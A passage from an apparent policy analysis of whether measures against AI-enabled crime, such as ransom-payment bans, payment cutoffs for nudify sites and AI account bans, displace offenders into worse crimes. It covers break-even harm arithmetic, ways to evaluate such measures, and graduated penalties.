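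Backups differ from the other five measures because they reduce harm even if no offender quits. Suppose better recovery cuts the harm of an ordinary attack by a quarter, and nobody quits but 10% of attackers switch to something three times as harmful as the original attack. Total harm is then 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.975 times its original level, a slight reduction. Britain's £90 million for small and medium-sized businesses will help them prevent and respond to attacks. The government has also set aside £60 million for a national "Cyber Shield" that uses AI agents for defence, but neither programme will make stolen records private again.

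### Two worked cases

The break-even rule can combine these forecasts into an estimate of total harm. Suppose 1,000 offenders each do one unit of harm, and a measure makes 300 of them quit. The invented figures below show two ways the other 700 might respond.

| | Moderate escalation | Rare disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Quit | 300 (30%) | 300 (30%) |
| Escalate | 50 (5%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Harm ratio | 4 | 500 |
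| Harm from those who escalate | 200 | 500 |
| Harm from those who carry on | 650 | 699 |
| Total harm | 850 | 1,199 |
| Change | 15% less | About 20% more |

In the second case, one person does enough harm to outweigh the benefit of 300 people quitting. The result also depends heavily on the share of offenders who escalate. If that share were 0.05% instead of 0.1%, total harm would fall by 5%. A government would have to know whether five or ten in every 10,000 offenders would escalate, and nobody has data that precise on people who misuse AI.

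A study could easily miss the disaster. If each of 1,000 offenders has a 0.1% chance of escalating, there is a 37% chance that none will. The researchers would then record a 30% fall in harm and might recommend a measure that increases harm on average. With 832 offenders, the number of accounts in Anthropic's analysis of malicious hacking, the chance of seeing no escalation would be 44%. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below the break-even point of 0.06%, researchers would need to follow about 5,000 offenders and find no escalation.

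So a lack of recorded disasters is weak evidence that a measure is safe. But a critic can use the same arithmetic to reject any measure by inventing a large enough harm ratio. Even if only one offender in 100,000 escalates, a harm ratio of 50,000 still produces a 20% increase. A supporter can likewise defend any measure by imagining that one of the people who quit would otherwise have caused the disaster.

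Anyone who proposes a harm ratio should explain how the worse crime would make money and why the measure would make it more attractive than quitting. They should count only the escalation that the measure causes, since some offenders turn to worse crimes anyway. The ratio should be the average harm of an escalated incident divided by the average harm of an original one. Comparing the worst imaginable escalation with a typical ransomware attack exaggerates the ratio, because ransomware also has extreme cases, such as the £1.9 billion attack on Jaguar Land Rover.

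Where no record supports a figure, it is more honest to publish the break-even ratio. Total harm falls as long as the ratio is below 7 in the first case and below 301 in the second. People can then argue about whether an escalation could plausibly be that harmful. If it could, the best response may be to protect its likely targets instead of abandoning the measure. For example, a government that fears attacks on hospitals' medical devices can secure those devices before it bans ransom payments.

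### How could an evaluation detect displacement?

Researchers need to know how much harm offenders were doing before the measure. More than 300 British businesses reported ransomware voluntarily in the past year, but many other victims probably didn't. If compulsory reporting and the ban on ransom payments start on the same day, recorded attacks may jump even if real attacks fall. Reporting should therefore start at least a year earlier, although this would delay the ban's benefits.

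AI companies' own figures are a poor baseline for judging a measure against misuse. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) notes that Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans and how many appeals it processes. Both numbers can rise because the company has become better at detecting misuse, even if misuse itself has not increased.

**Comparison group and staggered introduction.** A payment company could randomly divide nudify sites into groups and cut off one group every three months. Researchers would compare the sites that had lost payments with those that hadn't yet. If each group's sales fell when it lost payments, a single outside event, such as the release of a better image model, would be an unlikely explanation. Sites that seem to share an operator should go into the same group, or the operator could send customers to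 a site that still takes cards.

Even then, customers may move between unrelated sites and distort the comparison. Suppose the first group sells 300 fewer images a day and the waiting group sells 200 more because customers have moved there. The difference between the groups would suggest that the refusal prevented 500 sales a day, when total sales fell by only 100. Researchers should therefore also measure total sales, and could introduce the refusal country by country so that fewer customers can switch.

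Delaying action against some sites would leave the people in their images unprotected for longer. The delay is easier to justify if the payment company can't investigate every site at once anyway. Delay would be indefensible for sites that sell images of child sexual abuse. An AI company also shouldn't leave known extortionists active as a comparison group, but it could introduce a new identity check in stages while banning every offender it finds.

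A rise in another crime doesn't prove that the original offenders moved to it. In Newport News, Virginia, people claimed that closing a street-corner marijuana market had pushed dealers to another market. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that the second market sold heroin, was much smaller, and had none of the former marijuana dealers. Researchers could check this for AI misuse only if companies could recognise a banned user on a rival's service.

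AI companies have begun to build the channels for this. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that three of these companies were using the forum to detect rivals who copy their models. The forum's *Progress Update* describes plans to include companies that aren't members.

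To evaluate a measure, each company could convert banned users' payment and device details into codes, and an independent research body could look for matches across companies without seeing names. Companies would need clear legal permission to do this. The Frontier Model Forum warns that uncertainty about what they may share already hinders cooperation. The matches would still miss people who use stolen API keys or run open-weight models. Police records and interviews with convicted offenders could fill part of that gap.

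The number of attacks and the harm done by each should be measured separately. A measure that halves the number of attacks but doubles the harm of each leaves total harm unchanged, yet a count of attacks alone would make it look like a success. Anthropic's 0-to-100 risk score is useful for deciding which accounts to investigate, but it can't show how many times more harmful one attack was than another. Guru and colleagues add the score's components instead of multiplying them, so someone who has built working malware but attacked nobody can still score highly. The maximum score is also only about twice the average of 46.8, so the scale couldn't show that one attack did 500 times as much harm as another.

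Researchers should instead record what happened to the victims: money lost, days of cancelled treatment, people whose private records became public, injuries and deaths. They should publish these figures separately before combining them into one measure of harm. Readers who care more about the permanent exposure of private records than about lost money could then apply their own weights.

### How could a measure limit escalation?

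One approach is to close the likely substitutes together. A government could ban ransom payments for both encrypted files and stolen data while acting against the exchanges that gangs use. AI companies could share evidence about serious offenders so that each can decide whether to ban them. If the substitutes can't all be closed at once, the most harmful should be closed first. For example, a government that considers encryption more harmful than data theft should start by banning payments for encrypted files.

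Mistaken bans do much more harm when companies coordinate them. A security researcher who loses one account by mistake can use another company's model, but a shared ban could shut them out of all the leading ones. Each company would need to check the evidence itself and offer a quick appeal. Banning determined offenders from every supervised service may also send them to open-weight models, where no company can see what they do.

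Another approach is to keep heavier penalties for worse acts. In the clinic example, $6,000 of extra expected penalty was enough to make lawful work more attractive than threatening patients. But if the chance of punishment is only 1%, the extra punishment must seem as bad to the extortionist as losing $600,000. For a gang that the police can't reach, even a very long sentence may add almost nothing to the expected penalty. Catching more of the people who threaten patients would deter extortion more than lengthening their sentences.

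AI companies can also match their penalties to the seriousness of the misuse. A user who loses all access for a minor violation has nothing more to lose from that company, so the company could limit some users' access and reserve permanent bans and police referrals for serious crimes. According to Huxiu, OpenAI says it will reconsider a restriction if the user's behaviour or safeguards improve enough. This gives some users a reason to reform, but an extortionist could pretend to have reformed to regain access.

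Victims of the milder crimes may reasonably object to leniency that mainly protects other people. A government can often avoid this conflict by making the worse crime less rewarding or the lawful alternative more attractive. For example, people who have learned to break into networks may need help finding lawful work that uses those skills.
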